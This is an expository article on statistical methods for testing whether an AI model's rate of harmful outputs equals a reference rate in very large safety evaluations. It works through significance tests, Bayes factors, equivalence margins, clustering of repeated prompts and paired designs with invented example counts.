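# Testing Whether an AI Model's Rate of Harmful Outputs Equals a Reference Rate in Very Large Evaluations

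## Harm rates, reference rates and the hypothesis of exact equality

In a typical safety evaluation of a large language model, evaluators send the model a set of prompts and label each response as breaking a stated safety rule or not. The share of responses that break the rule is the model's harm rate. Developers, auditors and regulators mostly want this rate so they can check whether a new model stays within a permitted level, or whether it produces harmful outputs more often than the model it will replace.

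Evaluations of this kind now include hundreds of thousands or millions of responses. At that scale, a significance test can detect a difference too small to matter, while a Bayesian test of the same counts can favour the hypothesis that there is no difference. Much of this difficulty arises because evaluators commonly ask whether the model's harm rate is equal to the reference rate.

### From prompts to a rate

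*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure, used for a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. Contractors write prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 hazard categories, ranging from violent crime to bad financial advice. The chatbot under test answers each prompt once. A group of language models trained for the task then labels every response as violating or non-violating, and people check a small percentage of the labels. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge, and its mistakes affect the count of violating responses.

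If *n* is the number of responses and *k* the number labelled harmful, the observed harm rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}$$

The hat marks an estimate. The true harm rate, *p*, is the share of harmful responses the evaluator would find if they kept collecting responses indefinitely by the same procedure.

A harm rate means little unless the evaluator says which prompts it was measured on. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in ordinary ChatGPT traffic 110.2 times per 100,000 responses, or about 0.11%. On prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had caused misbehaviour before, the rate was 6.7%, about sixty times as high. Comparing one model's rate on ordinary traffic with another's on the hard prompts would therefore not show which model produces harmful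 outputs more often.

### Why the samples have become so large

Human labelling used to limit the size of an evaluation, but LLM judges have largely removed that limit. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that LlamaGuard, an automated safety filter, labelled 560,170 responses and flagged about 27,000 of them, just under 5%. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade about 1.3 million conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Roughly 700,000 of those conversations came from GPT-5.4. Prompts are no longer scarce either, since a developer can replay conversations from a deployed model and have a new model write the next response.

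The other reason is that the harms are rare. Across the GPT-5 series, the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in production run from 0.1 per 100,000 responses (extremist content, GPT-5) to 322.3 per 100,000 (fabricated facts, GPT-5.4). A small test set can easily miss harms at such rates altogether. With independent responses, the chance that *n* of them include no harmful one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

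A set of 1,000 responses has about one chance in three of containing no harmful output when the harm rate is 110.2 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content at 4.6 per 100,000. At that rate, even 10,000 responses would contain none about 63% of the time, so an evaluator who found none in such a set would learn very little.

Evaluators need more responses to detect rarer failures. The OpenAI team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in its GPT-5.4 sample, and assumed that its audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate it could reliably detect was about 0.003%, which corresponds to an expected 20 occurrences. The expected number has to be higher than ten because a sample can, by chance, contain fewer occurrences than expected. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing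 even in a sample of 1 million.

### The reference rate and a worked example

The evaluator compares the model's harm rate with a reference rate, *p*₀, which can be a fixed limit or another model's estimated harm rate.

The MLCommons benchmark uses both a fixed rate and a reference system's rate. Its top grade, Excellent, requires a harm rate of no more than 0.1%. The remaining grades depend on the system's harm rate divided by the reference system's. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns Good, and a ratio of 3 or more earns Poor. For the reference rate, Ghosh and colleagues use the higher of the harm rates of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights.

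For a developer, a more obvious reference rate is that of the model it already runs. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content 88.7 times per 100,000 responses, and Williams and colleagues used such earlier rates as a baseline forecast for GPT-5.4. Unlike a chosen limit of 0.1%, this kind of reference rate is an estimate, and a second sample of conversations would have given a slightly different figure.

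All the calculations below use one invented data set. A new model has produced 1,000,000 responses, and the judge has labelled 1,070 of them harmful. The observed harm rate is 0.107%, or 107 per 100,000. The reference rate is 0.100%, or 100 per 100,000, and for now we treat it as known exactly. If the model's true rate equalled the reference rate, the expected number of harmful responses would be 1,000, which is 70 fewer than the observed count. These rates are plausible because they lie between the two OpenAI figures for sexual content.

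### The standard error and the square-root rule

Seventy extra harmful responses could reflect a worse model or an unlucky million. To judge between these, the evaluator needs to know how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one through random sampling alone. That distance is the standard error. For a yes-or-no score, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives it as the square root of the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of items. If the true rate is the reference rate,

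$$SE_0 = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0000316$$

or 3.16 per 100,000. So if the evaluator could repeat the whole million-response evaluation many times on a model whose true rate was 100 per 100,000, about two thirds of the results would fall between 96.8 and 103.2. Putting the observed rate into the formula in place of the reference rate gives 3.27, a small difference here. The version with *p*₀ belongs to tests of equality, because such a test starts by supposing that the two rates are equal.

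The formula requires every label to be zero or one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* criticises an earlier work for applying it to fractional scores, where it gives wrong answers. The formula also requires independent responses, and responses to a thousand rewordings of the same prompt would not be independent.

Because *n* sits under a square root, precision is expensive. Four times as many responses halve the standard error, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. At the reference rate of the example:

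| Responses | Expected harmful responses | Standard error of the count | Standard error of the rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 0.316 |

The scatter in the count grows with the sample, but more slowly than the count itself, so the scatter in the rate shrinks.

The gap in the example is 7 per 100,000. It would be undetectable in an evaluation of 10,000 responses, where the standard error is more than four times the gap and the expected excess is less than one harmful response. With 100 million responses, the same gap would be about 22 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The model would be equally dangerous in both cases, and only the precision of the measurement would differ. The rule also doesn't help with errors unrelated to sampling, such as a judge that consistently flags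 harmless medical advice.

### What "exactly equal" means

The hypothesis of equality, in symbols, is

$$H_0: p = p_0$$

and the alternative is that *p* takes some other value. In the example the null hypothesis is *p* = 0.001. It allows no tolerance: a true rate of 0.0010001 would make it false, although the difference amounts to one harmful response in ten million.

Statisticians call the hypothesis of exact equality a sharp null hypothesis because it specifies a single value, while the alternative covers a range. Edwards, Lindman and Savage used the term in 1963, when they observed that many classical significance tests compare a sharp null with a diffuse alternative. Berger and Sellke call it a point null in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (1987), and other authors call it a precise null.

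A "sharp" null hypothesis means something different in the literature on randomised experiments, where an experimenter randomly assigns units (patients, say, or plots of land) to a treatment or a control. Fisher's sharp null, named after R. A. Fisher, is the hypothesis that the treatment affects no unit. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) traces the general definition to the statistician Donald Rubin. Under that definition, a null hypothesis is sharp if, together with the observed data, it determines what each unit's outcome would have been under the condition it was not assigned to. The weak null, associated with Jerzy Neyman, requires only that the treatment have no effect on average.

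In a safety evaluation, the prompts can be treated as the units and the switch from the old model to the new one as the treatment. Suppose the old model responds harmfully to 1,000 prompts out of a million. The new model responds safely to 400 of those but harmfully to 400 others that the old model had handled safely. The harm rate is unchanged, so *p* = *p*₀ and the weak null are both exactly true. Fisher's sharp null is false, since the switch changed the outcome for 800 prompts. The hypothesis *p* = *p*₀ is sharp in the sense of Edwards and his co-authors, but as a claim about prompts it resembles the experimenters' *weak* null, because it concerns the overall rate and not any particular prompt. With a chatbot, a claim about particular prompts is awkward to formulate, because the same model can reply safely to a prompt on one run and harmfully on the next.

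Fisher never explicitly wrote about what each unit would have done under either treatment, as *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015) points out. Later authors read the unit-by-unit hypothesis into his work. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, showed that in many realistic experiments the standard tests reject Neyman's null but fail to reject Fisher's. This is surprising because if no unit responds to the treatment, the average effect must be zero, so data that rule out a zero average should also rule out Fisher's hypothesis.

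For yes-or-no outcomes, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, also keeps the false-alarm rate within its stated limit under the weak null, provided that the experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of units to each treatment. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) proved this in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*. An evaluator who randomly sends half of the prompts to each model can therefore use the test to check whether the models' average harm rates are equal, without assuming anything about individual prompts. From here on, "sharp null" means only *p* = *p*₀.

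### The p-value, the Bayes factor and the effect size

Analysts have three common ways to report on the sharp null, and each yields a different kind of number.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as far from it as those observed. With a sample as large as the one in the example, the analyst can get it from the gap between the two rates, measured in standard errors:

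$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{SE_0}, \qquad \text{p-value} = 2\,[1 - \Phi(|z|)]$$

Here Φ(|*z*|) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below |*z*|, and the factor of 2 counts departures in both directions. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association corrected this and other misreadings in a formal statement, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduced in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. One of its principles, directly relevant to large evaluations, is that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough.

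A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. In the form used here it is

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}$$

so that a value above 1 favours the null. The top line is easy to compute, because the null names a single rate. The alternative names no rate in particular, and the analyst must first say which harm rates to expect, and how strongly, if the null is false. This is the prior under the alternative, π(*p*). The bottom line is then an average over all those rates:

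$$P(\text{data} \mid H_1) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, \pi(p)\, dp$$

Two analysts with the same counts but different priors for the harm rate will get different Bayes factors. Harold Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes his number as the posterior odds in favour of the null when its prior probability is one half. For any other prior probability, the analyst multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor to get the posterior odds, a rule that the entry on the *Bayes factor* in The Book of Statistical Proofs derives from Bayes' theorem. For example, a BF₀₁ of 4 turns even odds into a probability of 80% for the null.

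*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) describes the Bayes factor as a ratio of densities and the p-value as a tail probability. A p-value is the total probability, under the null, of the observed result and all more extreme results. The Bayes factor uses only the observed result and compares its density under the two hypotheses.

The effect size is simply how large the difference is. An evaluator can state it as a rate difference, a rate ratio or a number of extra harmful outputs:

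$$\hat p - p_0, \qquad \frac{\hat p}{p_0}, \qquad N(\hat p - p_0)$$

where *N* is the number of responses over which the evaluator wants to count the harm. In the example, these are 7 per 100,000, a ratio of 1.07, and 70 extra harmful outputs in every million responses. Unlike the p-value, none of these figures drifts towards an extreme merely because the sample grows. They also carry no verdict until somebody decides how large a difference would matter.

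Three competent analysts could report different conclusions from the invented data. One runs a significance test and reports that the model's harm rate differs from the reference rate. Another computes a Bayes factor and reports that the data favour equality. The third reports an increase of 7% and calls it negligible, or serious if the model will answer a billion prompts a month. Significance tests and Bayes factors have also disagreed on real data. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) re-examines an extrasensory perception experiment in which a supposedly gifted person tried to disturb an even stream of zeros and ones. Over 104,490,000 trials, the share of successes was 0.5001768. The p-value against an even split was 0.0003, but the Bayes factor was 12 in favour of an even split, with every possible rate equally likely under the alternative.

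## Setting the question before the data are seen

In the extrasensory perception experiment, the reference rate came from the laws of chance. In physics, it sometimes comes from a theory. Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, discusses an example in which a theory predicts that exactly one fifth of particle collisions will be of a certain type. No theory predicts a chatbot's harm rate, so the evaluator has to choose the reference rate, as well as the prompts, the direction of the comparison and how large a difference matters. Each choice can change the verdict on the same counts.

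### A fixed limit or the previous model

An evaluator who compares a model's rate with a fixed limit, such as the 0.1% that MLCommons requires for its top grade, is testing whether the model is acceptable. If the reference is the previous model's rate, the evaluator is testing whether the replacement will produce harmful outputs more often. The two tests can give different answers, because a new model may improve on a bad predecessor and still exceed the limit. It may also triple its predecessor's rate, from 20 to 60 per 100,000, and stay below the limit of 100 per 100,000.

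When the reference rate is a fixed limit, equality is rarely an interesting hypothesis. People choose a limit such as 0.1% because it is a round number, and nobody expects a model's rate of harmful outputs to equal it exactly. The important question is whether the rate is above or below the limit. Equality is a more natural hypothesis when the reference is the previous model's rate, at least if little has changed between the two models.

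The previous model's rate has two drawbacks as a reference. It adds its own sampling error to the comparison, and it changes with every release. If a developer accepts each new model as long as its harm rate is no more than 10% above the last one's, eight releases that each raise the rate by the full 10% will more than double it, even though every model passes. A developer can guard against this by also checking each model against a fixed limit.

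### Which prompts

The prompts should come from ordinary traffic if the decision concerns how much harm ordinary users will encounter, and from people trying to misuse the model if it concerns resistance to deliberate misuse. Both models should be tested on the same mix of prompts, because even a modest shift within ordinary traffic can make the comparison misleading.

Suppose a model breaks the rule 500 times per 100,000 responses on medical prompts and 50 times per 100,000 on everything else. When medical prompts make up 11.1% of traffic, its overall harm rate is 100 per 100,000. When their share grows to 12.7%, the overall rate rises to 107, even though the model has not changed. This increase equals the whole excess in the invented data set. An evaluator who takes the old model's rate from spring traffic and the new model's from autumn traffic could easily mistake a change in traffic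 for a difference between the models. Running both models on the same prompts or fixing each category's weight in advance avoids this mistake.

### One direction or both

In a two-sided test, either a rise or a fall in the harm rate counts as evidence against the null. This makes sense when a fall would also call for action. For instance, a sudden drop after a change of serving software might mean that the model has started to refuse everything. For a release decision, usually only a rise matters, so a one-sided test is the better choice. As PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing* explains, the null hypothesis is then a region rather than a single value. Here the region is every rate at or below the reference rate.

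The evaluator has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the data. A one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one when the observed rate differs from the reference rate in the chosen direction. Someone who looks at the counts first and then tests in the direction of the observed difference will raise false alarms 10% of the time while claiming 5%.

Replacing the single value with a region can also reduce the conflict between p-values and Bayesian results. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, note that the two are often similar when the null covers everything on one side of the reference. The conflict remains in a one-sided test of *p* = *p*₀ against *p* > *p*₀, because the null is still a single value.

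A test of the null hypothesis *p* ≤ *p*₀ can provide evidence that the model is worse than its predecessor, but a non-significant result does not establish that it is no worse, since the sample may have been too small. An evaluator who wants to show that the model is no worse has to make *p* > *p*₀ the null hypothesis and try to reject it. At the 5% significance level, a model with exactly its predecessor's harm rate would then fail 95% of the time. To give such a model a fair chance of passing, the evaluator must tolerate some increase in the rate, and the largest tolerable increase is the margin, δ.

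| Question | Null hypothesis | What the evaluator can conclude by rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate equal to the reference? | *p* = *p*₀ | The rates differ, by an unknown amount |
| Is the model worse? | *p* ≤ *p*₀ | The model is worse, by an unknown amount |
| Is the model at most tolerably worse? | *p* ≥ *p*₀ + δ | Any increase is smaller than δ |
| Is the rate close to the reference? | *p* is at least δ away from *p*₀ | Any difference, up or down, is smaller than δ |

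The last row describes an equivalence test. Exact equality is missing from the right-hand column because no finite sample can establish it.

### Can two harm rates be exactly equal?

Many statisticians think that testing a sharp null is pointless because it is false before anyone collects data. Spanos traces this "large *n* problem" to Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1938 that one can always reject a null hypothesis of this kind with a large enough sample. *Everything Is Significant* (2017) quotes Berkson alongside a later researcher who studied public opinion in 700 subjects. He was happy at first to find so many significant correlations with education, age, income and sex, but learned from experience that nearly every comparison in a large study comes out significant.

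The psychologist Paul Meehl called this background of small, real correlations the "crud factor". Ferguson (2021) measured it in two data sets, correlating self-reported delinquency with 15 variables that had little theoretical relevance to aggression in the first, and conduct problems with 14 nonsensical variables in the second. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and some were close to or above 0.10. Meehl's evidence came largely from observing people, whose traits and circumstances are correlated with one another, so it doesn't automatically apply to a controlled comparison of two models. But according to Broers (2021), Meehl and the statisticians John Tukey and Jacob Cohen thought the null hypothesis was bound to be false in randomised experiments too.

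The crud factor can also serve as an excuse for ignoring effects that matter. Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, observe that researchers often invoke it to discount tiny but statistically significant effects. A tiny correlation may well be uninteresting in psychology, but a tiny rise in a dangerous output might injure people when a chatbot has a billion users.

Shalizi (2015), in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*, supplies the mathematics. If the true difference is not zero, the distance from the null in standard errors grows roughly as

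$$z \approx \sqrt{n}\,\frac{p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

and the p-value shrinks exponentially with *n*. At the reference rate of the example, a true difference of 1 per 100,000 typically reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors at about 38 million responses. A difference of 0.1 per 100,000 needs about 3.8 billion, which a popular chatbot may produce in a few months. Spanos sees nothing wrong with this behaviour, since a sensitive test ought to detect small differences. The mistake, in his view, is to treat a rejection as evidence for a difference of some particular size.

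Shalizi's argument shows what happens if the difference is not zero. Whether it ever is zero depends on the case, and physicists disagree sharply with most statisticians about this. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) collects opinions on both sides. The statistician Joseph Kadane had looked for 15 years for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe, and found only one, in a test of an astrologer. Arnold Zellner replied that physical laws such as *E* = *mc*² are precise hypotheses and that nobody should rule them out in advance. Jeffreys designed his test for such hypotheses. It gives the hypothesized value a nonzero prior probability and spreads the rest over the alternatives.

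Proton decay shows how close to the truth a point null can be. In the currently accepted theory of particle physics, the decay rate is above zero but below 10⁻¹⁸⁷ per year. Cousins (2021) explains in *Testing a sharp null hypothesis versus a continuous alternative* that a huge detector in Japan could pick up a rate of about 10⁻³³ per year. No experiment that physicists could build would distinguish the predicted rate from exactly zero.

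Berger and Delampady take a middle position. They write that an exactly true null hypothesis is "rare, and perhaps impossible". Even if talking to plants does nothing for their growth, small biases in the experiment will keep the measured effect from being exactly zero. Vitamin C surely has some effect on the common cold, perhaps a minuscule one. People actually have in mind the hypothesis that the effect lies in a narrow interval around zero, and a hypothesis of exactly zero is a convenient approximation to it.

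Casella and Berger (1987) objected that a hypothesis can be interesting without being likely. Whether two populations are equal may matter because of what equality would tell us about them, even when nobody gives it a high prior probability. In their view, Berger and Delampady's results mainly concern Bayesians who actually believe that the true value lies in the narrow interval.

This objection helps separate two situations that safety evaluators face. In the first, a developer has trained a new model or trained the old one further. A harm rate is an average over a very large number of prompts, each with its own probability of a harmful response, and training shifts many of those probabilities. The increases and decreases could cancel exactly only by coincidence. Equality isn't credible here, so the developer learns almost nothing new from a small p-value against it. The open questions are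 the size and direction of the difference.

In the second situation, the developer moves the same model weights to a new serving system. The new hardware may round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a word, but there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour harmful words over harmless ones. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, describes a medical parallel in which two drugs share the same basic mechanism of action and there is a reasonable chance that their average effects differ negligibly or not at all. A larger change in the harm rate is also realistic, because a faulty migration could drop the safety instructions from every prompt and raise the rate. A prior that concentrates some probability at "practically no change" and spreads the rest over larger changes therefore fits this situation well. It fits less well if the new system stores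 the weights at lower precision, since that alters the model itself.

### When a point can stand in for an interval

Even with identical weights, the credible hypothesis is that the rate lies in a narrow interval around the reference rate. An evaluator may replace that interval with a point only if, as Berger and Sellke put it, the probability of the observed data is nearly constant across the interval. In practice, the interval must be small compared with the standard error.

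Berger and Delampady calculated how narrow an interval around the reference rate must be for a point null to approximate it well. For a result just significant at the 0.05 level, the point null distorts the p-value by no more than 10% if the interval extends at most 0.22 standard errors on either side of the reference rate. The corresponding limit for the Bayes factor is 0.47 standard errors, provided that the prior under the alternative is broad. The Bayesian limit is looser because the calculation averages over the interval, so a better fit at one edge partly offsets a worse fit at the other. The p-value for an interval is instead calculated at the edge nearest the data.

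Suppose the evaluator regards any rate within 1% of the reference as practically equal to it, which in the example means 99 to 101 per 100,000. With a million responses, this interval extends 0.32 standard errors each way, which is narrow enough for the Bayes factor but slightly too wide for the p-value. With 100 million, it extends more than three standard errors each way. The last column below gives the p-value against the interval for a result whose p-value against the point is 0.05.

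| Responses | Standard error, per 100,000 | Distance from the reference to the edge, in standard errors | P-value against the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 0.89 |

At a million responses, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed rate of 106.2, well outside the interval, so it makes little difference whether the evaluator tests the point or the interval. At 100 million, it corresponds to 100.6. This rate is inside the interval, so the data are consistent with practical equality, but the difference is still significant under the test of the point. Casella and Berger raised the same issue with a sample of 25, for which they found that the interval could extend from the point by at most 0.08 times the standard deviation of a single observation. This limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the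 square root of the sample size.

Berger and Delampady also questioned how relevant the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is. The paradox arises as the sample grows without limit while the null remains a point, but a real null with some width stops behaving like a point once the sample is large enough. Their objection applies to a safety evaluation of two separately trained models, because a developer can reach 100 million responses by replaying traffic, but not to proton decay, since no detector will ever get near a precision of 10⁻¹⁸⁷.

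### Setting the margin

The width of "practically equal" should depend on what a difference would do. One way to work this out starts from the choice that the developer faces: release the new model now, or spend a month fixing it while users keep the old one. Let *N* be the number of responses in that month, *c* the expected cost of one harmful response, and *D* the cost of the delay. Releasing a model whose harm rate is higher by *d* costs an extra *N* × *d* × *c*. The margin is the difference at which this equals the cost of waiting:

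$$\delta = \frac{D}{N\,c}$$

More severe harms and heavier traffic make the margin narrower. A costly delay makes it wider.

The invented data set does not specify which rule the model broke, so the same counts can represent a mild harm or a grave one. Suppose the chatbot gives a billion responses a month and a month's delay costs $2 million. The mild harm is an insult to the user, which costs the developer and the user a combined $10. The grave harm is a dangerous drug dose. If one in a hundred responses giving such a dose leads to an injury that costs $20,000, the expected cost of each of these responses is $200.

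| | Mild harm (an insult) | Grave harm (a dangerous dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of one harmful response | $10 | $200 |
| Extra harmful responses a month that would cost $2 million | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Margin, per 100,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Responses needed for the margin to equal three standard errors | about 225,000 | about 90 million |

The observed excess of 7 per 100,000 is well within the first margin but seven times the second. If the true excess is the same, it means 70,000 extra harmful responses a month, at a cost of $700,000 if they are insults and $14 million if they are dangerous doses. The bottom row shows that a million responses are more than enough to test for insults at the first margin and far too few to test for dangerous doses at the second. An evaluator who sets the margin before collecting data can choose a sample size to suit it.

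The figures also show that the evaluator has to test the margin itself, because a test of exact equality can't substitute for that test. With a million responses, the mild margin extends more than six standard errors on each side, far beyond the limits that Berger and Delampady give.

The formula is reliable only if the costs entered into it are accurate. A developer bears most of the cost of a delay and users bear most of the harm, so the developer has a motive to overstate *D* and understate *c*, and someone else should check both. A grave harm at 100 per 100,000 would be alarming in any model, which is another reason to keep a fixed limit as well. For some harms, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands, assigning a cost to each response makes little sense, and people may refuse to tolerate any increase, but counting responses can't show that there has been no increase.

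The evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the counts. Once the result is known to be 107 against a reference of 100, choosing the margin also decides the verdict. The excess of 7 is tolerable under a margin of 10 but not under a margin of 5, and someone could find credible cost estimates to support either margin. A test's stated error rate applies to a rule chosen without using the data. If the margin can be widened to cover any observed excess, a model can pass at any harm rate.

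A dated plan that specifies the reference rate, the prompts, the direction and the margin prevents this. Circumstances may still change for reasons unrelated to the result. If traffic turns out to be ten times the forecast, the margin should shrink to a tenth of its planned size, and the evaluator should report the verdict under both the planned and the revised margin.

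## Running a significance test on a very large sample

Suppose that before collecting any data, the evaluator wrote a plan to run a two-sided test against a reference rate of 100 per 100,000 and reject exact equality if the p-value fell below 0.05. The evaluator then collects a million responses, and 1,070 are harmful. The test takes one line of arithmetic, but most of the work is checking whether the formula suits the way the evaluator collected the data. In this example, a poor fit is enough to reverse the result.

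### Against a fixed reference rate

A one-sample test compares one model's count with a rate that the evaluator treats as known. With an expected count of 1,000 and a standard error of 31.6,

$$z = \frac{1{,}070 - 1{,}000}{31.6} = 2.21, \qquad \text{p-value} = 0.027$$

The evaluator rejects exact equality. An exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of about 0.028, so the normal approximation is good enough at this sample size. If the evaluator had planned to test only for a rise, the p-value would be 0.013.

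The smallest count above 1,000 that reaches significance is 1,062, so the result would not have been significant with nine fewer harmful labels among the million responses. An LLM judge can easily mislabel that many.

The calculation also assumes that the reference rate is exactly 100 per 100,000 and that the responses are independent. One or both of these assumptions are often false.

### When the reference rate is an estimate

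If the reference rate came from a million responses by the previous model, 1,000 of them harmful, the comparison has to allow for sampling error in both rates.

A two-sample test takes this into account. Under the null hypothesis the models share one rate, and the best estimate of it pools the data: 2,070 harmful responses in 2,000,000, or 103.5 per 100,000. Writing that pooled rate as *p̄*, and the old model's estimated rate and sample size with a subscript 0,

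$$z = \frac{\hat p - \hat p_0}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}} = \frac{7.00}{4.55} = 1.54, \qquad \text{p-value} = 0.12$$

with the rates in the fraction given per 100,000. The evaluator no longer rejects equality. The new model would have needed 90 extra harmful responses to reach significance, where 62 were enough against a fixed rate.

Collecting more responses from the new model can't reduce the standard error of the difference below 3.16 per 100,000, because the old model's sample has only one million responses. A larger sample from the old model may be easier to get, since the developer already has its traffic. With 10 million responses from the old model at the same rate, *z* rises to 2.10 and the p-value falls to 0.035.

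A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a version of this test for the ratio of two rates. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests.) For rare harms and equal sample sizes, with *k* and *k*₀ as the two counts of harmful responses, it amounts to

$$z \approx \frac{\ln(k/k_0)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k_0}}} = \frac{0.0677}{0.0440} = 1.54$$

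The formula no longer contains the number of responses. The precision of a ratio of rare rates depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs the evaluator finds, so a million responses with only ten harmful ones give an imprecise estimate of the ratio.

### Several responses to the same prompt

In the earlier case of a fixed reference rate, the million responses might have come from 100,000 prompts, with ten responses to each. Some prompts are much more likely than others to draw a harmful reply, so after one harmful response to a prompt, a second is less surprising and adds less information than a response to a new prompt would.

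The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the responses to one prompt are. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one response to a prompt is harmful, another response to the same prompt will be harmful about 30% of the time. If σ² is the variance of a single zero-or-one label, the total for a prompt with *m* responses has the variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

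The first term is the variance that independent responses would have. The second comes from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of responses, each of which contributes ρσ². The factor in square brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect, shows how much clustering inflates the variance. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is

$$1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, about 1.92, from 3.16 to 6.08 per 100,000. *z* falls from 2.21 to 1.15, and the p-value rises from 0.027 to about 0.25. The million responses give about the same precision as 270,000 independent ones.

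The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but some correlation is almost certain. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four small open models 20 times, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the replies are). An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. The rest got the same label all 20 times, which would be very unlikely if each response were an independent draw from the model's overall mix of refusals and compliance.

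The correlation depends on the settings and the type of harm. Across five seeds, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at temperature one. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses agreed, and found that 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. The prompts were blunt harmful requests to models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures don't apply to ordinary traffic on a large model. An evaluator has to estimate the correlation from the evaluation's own data.

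The evaluator can do this without calculating ρ by computing the harm rate for each prompt, taking the standard deviation of those 100,000 rates, and dividing it by the square root of 100,000. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the result is the correct standard error and already accounts for clustering.

Repeating prompts reduces the standard error less than adding new ones. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for 100,000 prompts is 10.0 per 100,000 with one response to each, 6.1 with ten, and 5.5 with a hundred (ten million responses in all). A million different prompts with one response each would give 3.2. Repeated responses are still useful for learning whether a model sometimes fails on a given prompt, but new prompts are better for estimating an overall rate.

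Both problems can occur together. If the reference rate came from the old model's million responses to a separate set of 100,000 prompts, with the same clustering, *z* is 0.80 and the p-value is 0.42.

| How the evaluator collected the data | *z* | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses, fixed reference rate | 2.21 | 0.027 |
| Independent responses, reference rate estimated from another million | 1.54 | 0.12 |
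| Ten responses per prompt, fixed reference rate | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Ten responses per prompt, reference rate estimated in the same way | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The observed rates are 107 and 100 in every row.

### The same prompts for both models

Giving both models the same prompts guards against a shift in the mix of prompts and can also recover some of the lost precision.

In a paired design of this kind, each prompt has one of four outcomes: both models respond harmfully, neither does, only the old one does, or only the new one does. The prompts on which the models agree have no effect on the difference between their rates. McNemar's test therefore discards them and looks only at the prompts on which the models differ. Let *b* be the number on which only the old model was harmful and *c* the number on which only the new one was. If the two harm rates are equal, a prompt on which the models differ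 is as likely to count against one as against the other, just as a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails. The exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. When *c* is larger than *b*,

$$\text{p-value} = 2\sum_{i=c}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose the old and new models each answer the same million prompts once and give 1,000 and 1,070 harmful responses, as before. The result now depends on how many prompts both models answered harmfully.

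| Both harmful | Only the old model | Only the new model | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 600 | 670 | 0.053 |
| 700 | 300 | 370 | 0.008 |

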